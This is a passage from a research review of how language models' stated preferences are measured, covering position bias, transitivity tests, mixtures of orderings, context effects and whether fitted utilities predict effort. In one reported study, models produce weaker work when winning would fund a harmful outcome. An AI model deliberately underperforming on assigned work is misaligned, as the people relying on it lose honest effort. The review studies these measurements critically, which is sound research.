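When models had no clear preference between two options, they often picked the same letter regardless of the order in which the options appeared. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference. They averaged each option's choice frequency across the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that this improved the fit.

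A strong position bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose option a is better than b by one unit of log-odds, and whichever option is labeled A gets a four-unit bonus. The model then picks a 99% of the time when it is labeled A and 5% of the time when it is labeled B. The average is 52%, but without the bias the model would pick a 73% of the time. Averaging the two log-odds instead of the two frequencies would recover the one-unit difference exactly. Two conditions are enough to remove this initial bias because the experimenter can reverse it by swapping the options' positions.

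*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same idea to wording. It asks models whether using a tool would be wise, then whether it would be unwise. A model that favors one answer, such as "no", looks more cautious about tools in one version and less cautious in the other, so comparing the two separates this preference from real caution. Seven of 16 models leaned the same way on caution under all three reversed wordings as under the original, while three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B leaned the opposite way under all three. Under five rewordings that kept the direction of the question, at least 15 of the 16 models looked cautious, but such rewordings can't reveal a preference for one answer because it shifts the results the same way in every version.

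### Several orderings or one noisy one

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model's inconsistent choices come from several orderings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models had to judge which of two US cities had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs, and the researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders.

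They first measured how far the choices violated strong transitivity. They sorted the items by average win rate, and for every three items a, b and c in that order they calculated the shortfall

max[P(a,b), P(b,c)] − P(a,c)

and counted it as zero if negative. To find out how large the average shortfall could be by chance, they fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two items' average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and also when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately.

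Next, they fitted a mixture of up to five logit scales. For each comparison, one scale is drawn from the mixture, and the choice is then either a coin toss or follows that scale. The effective number of orderings is 1 if one scale has all the weight and k if k scales share it equally. The table gives this number, followed in brackets by the median excess shortfall over the separate wording-and-order conditions, in percentage points.

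| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (7.8) | 4.1 (2.1) | 1.6* (2.4) | 3.0 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (2.6) | 2.0 (1.9) | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (4.1) | 1.0 (2.8) | 1.0 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (3.3) | 1.0 (3.1) | 3.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (9.2) | 1.0 (7.7) | 3.5* (5.8) | 4.9 (6.3) |
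| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (3.9) | 4.5 (5.5) | 1.9 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (8.6) | 3.0* (–) | 1.0 (1.7) | 1.1 (0.02) |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

In nine of the 28 cases, the mixture needed only one ordering, or barely more. These cases did not have especially small violations. OLMo had the largest excess on half-lives but a single ordering, while DeepSeek had about four orderings and a much smaller excess. By the paper's estimates, violations of strong transitivity are therefore a poor sign of multiple orderings. Estimates near five orderings are uncertain, because the mixture was limited to five components and, in simulations, recovered five less reliably than smaller numbers.

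The test by Chawla and colleagues rules out a single ordering with equal noise for every item, but not the 2025 model of Mazeika and colleagues, which gives each outcome its own variance. Under a fixed ordering, one unusually erratic option is enough to break strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues claim that no single ordering with any independent, identically distributed noise can explain the violations. They also write, incorrectly, that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and they list the 2025 model among those they have excluded.

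The city task suggests that unequal noise could matter. Denver ranks 41st in DeepSeek's dominant component but third in two others, which have a combined weight of 41%. Triples that include Denver violate strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. A single ordering with a large variance for Denver would describe much the same behaviour. The mixture often predicted held-out pairs better than a single logit scale, with or without coin tosses, but the researchers did not compare it with a single scale that has a separate variance for each item. They acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings.

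Analysing the two option orders separately also lets position bias distort the results. In each condition, the item with the lower number always comes first, so the bias helps the better item in some pairs and the worse item in others. Suppose a is 1.5 units of log-odds above b, b is 1.5 above c, and the first option gets a bonus of one unit. If the items are numbered in the order c, a, b, the model picks a over b 92% of the time but a over c only 88%. These choices violate strong transitivity even though they come from one scale with equal noise. Averaging over both orders prevents this, but the pooled data also mix four wordings, which could each produce a different ordering. A better check would keep one wording and average over the two orders.

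A cycle of majority choices is stronger evidence, because no single ordering with symmetric noise can produce one. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This is one of 19,600 possible triples, so a convincing test would count the statistically significant cycles.

The same method can compare versions of a model by treating each release as a different period of one chooser. On the moral dilemmas, the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

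### Testing for any mixture of orderings

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested separately whether models' choices fit one ordering and whether they fit a mixture of orderings, without assuming logit scales. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as physical harm and disloyalty. Six levels of severity, each tested with both option orders, gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer, with reasoning modes off.

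Majority choices formed a single ordering in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than expected by chance, since 21 random majorities form an ordering of seven options only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2's majorities formed one in ten of its 12 sets. Only eight of the 60 sets had an ordering with majorities of at least 90% in every pair, and six of those were GPT-5.2's. A mixture of orderings could explain the choices in just 13 of the 60 sets, so mixtures do not generally explain these models' inconsistency. However, this test is strict because the probabilities are exact, so even a small violation cannot be attributed to sampling error.

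Reversing the option order changed the ranking, or changed which choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok's ranking almost reversed. Strong position bias could cause this if the options in each pair followed the order of a fixed list, because a model that always picked the first option would appear to rank the options in list order, and in the opposite order when the pairs were reversed.

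Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models passed both tests, with similar rankings. Gemini had failed the mixture test in every set but passed it after averaging, because violations in different directions cancelled out. If position bias explains the differences between orders, averaging over the two orders is a sensible way to estimate a ranking, but it is not evidence that the model has that ranking in any one condition. The same doubt applies to the fits of Mazeika and colleagues, which use only averaged orders.

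In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the newest models in these studies, choose among 18 watches. They measured how far the observed choice probabilities were from the nearest ones that a mixture of orderings could produce. Eighteen options have about 6.4 quadrillion rankings, so the researchers replaced the list of rankings with an equivalent set of inequalities. Their method took about two minutes, whereas earlier methods had not finished after 24 hours.

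No mixture of orderings fitted either model's choices, and GPT-6 Luna was significantly further from a fit than DeepSeek V4 Flash. A mixture of logit scales is a random utility model, so adding more components would not produce a fit. The distance does not identify the cause, which could be position bias or an effect of the other watches on the menu.

### When the surrounding task changes

People usually ask a language model to choose something as part of a larger task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. They could reason briefly before answering.

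In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Choices differed significantly between pairs of contexts in 37% of 300 comparisons, ranging from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context had a significant effect in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in three of 30 and temperature in eight of 150. The paraphrasing and temperature results are close to what chance would produce. However, the test checks only whether choice probabilities are equal, so a change in noise could also produce a significant difference, even if the preference ordering stayed the same.

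Rankings and ratios of utilities are more informative, because a change in noise alone scales every utility difference by the same factor without changing either. Both changed in the second experiment, where the models chose between 50 outcomes. The rankings stayed broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but an outcome's rank differed significantly between two contexts in 22% of 2,500 comparisons, after correction for multiple testing. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and neutral contexts.

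Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of an outcome called "no change" to zero and calculated the ratio of utilities for each pair of outcomes in all five contexts. They then divided each pair's largest ratio by its smallest, and the median result was 2.47. This measure overstates the shifts, because the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true ratio stays the same. But sampling error alone would produce 2.47 only if each ratio had an error of about 40%, which seems too large given that every outcome appeared in 980 choices per context. The largest shifts, by a factor of 38 or more in one pair in 20, are less reliable because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. The size of the shifts also depends on the assumed normal curve, especially where choices are nearly certain.

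Trhlik and colleagues call these utility ratios exchange rates, but Mazeika and colleagues used the term differently in their 2025 paper. They estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o treats as equal to one life in another, and reported about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A common ordering of all the quantities would determine that number, because it depends only on which quantities are equally good. A ratio of utilities requires a common scale. A median shift of 2.47 in these ratios is therefore evidence against a common scale, but it does not mean that the number of lives changed by that factor.

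Rewording a question affects a model's choices less if the meaning stays the same. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between two films at a time from a list of 200. They tested rewordings on the four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen2.5-Plus. Rankings based on which film the model would "prefer", "like more" or find "closer to your taste" had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Repeated runs with identical wording agreed about as well, at 0.83 to 0.93 across all eight models, so the rewordings themselves had little effect.

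When the same four models had to recommend a film to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. Their preferences may still have been stable, since a person can love one film and recommend another. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were on average more than twice as likely to pick a premium product if the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use, and a similar explanation may apply. By contrast, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose coherently between investment portfolios, and that the main failures came from details of the question that should not have mattered.

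### Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour

If a fitted utility scale describes what a model values, it might also predict how hard the model works for an outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

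Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The judges could detect differences in quality, since 77% of the time they preferred work written after an explicit instruction to try hard. Models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful. The judges preferred that work to work with no such consequence only 40% of the time.

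The result shows a limit on what the fitted utilities can predict, but it does not show that the ordering was wrong. Someone with firm preferences may work equally hard for any good cause, and in three of the four sets of outcomes, both prizes saved lives. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

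Preference weights estimated from standard one-off choices also differ from those estimated from play in strategic games, according to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). In the one-off choices, every model seemed to put much more weight on the environment than it did in the games, and models generally put more weight on their partner's payoff too.
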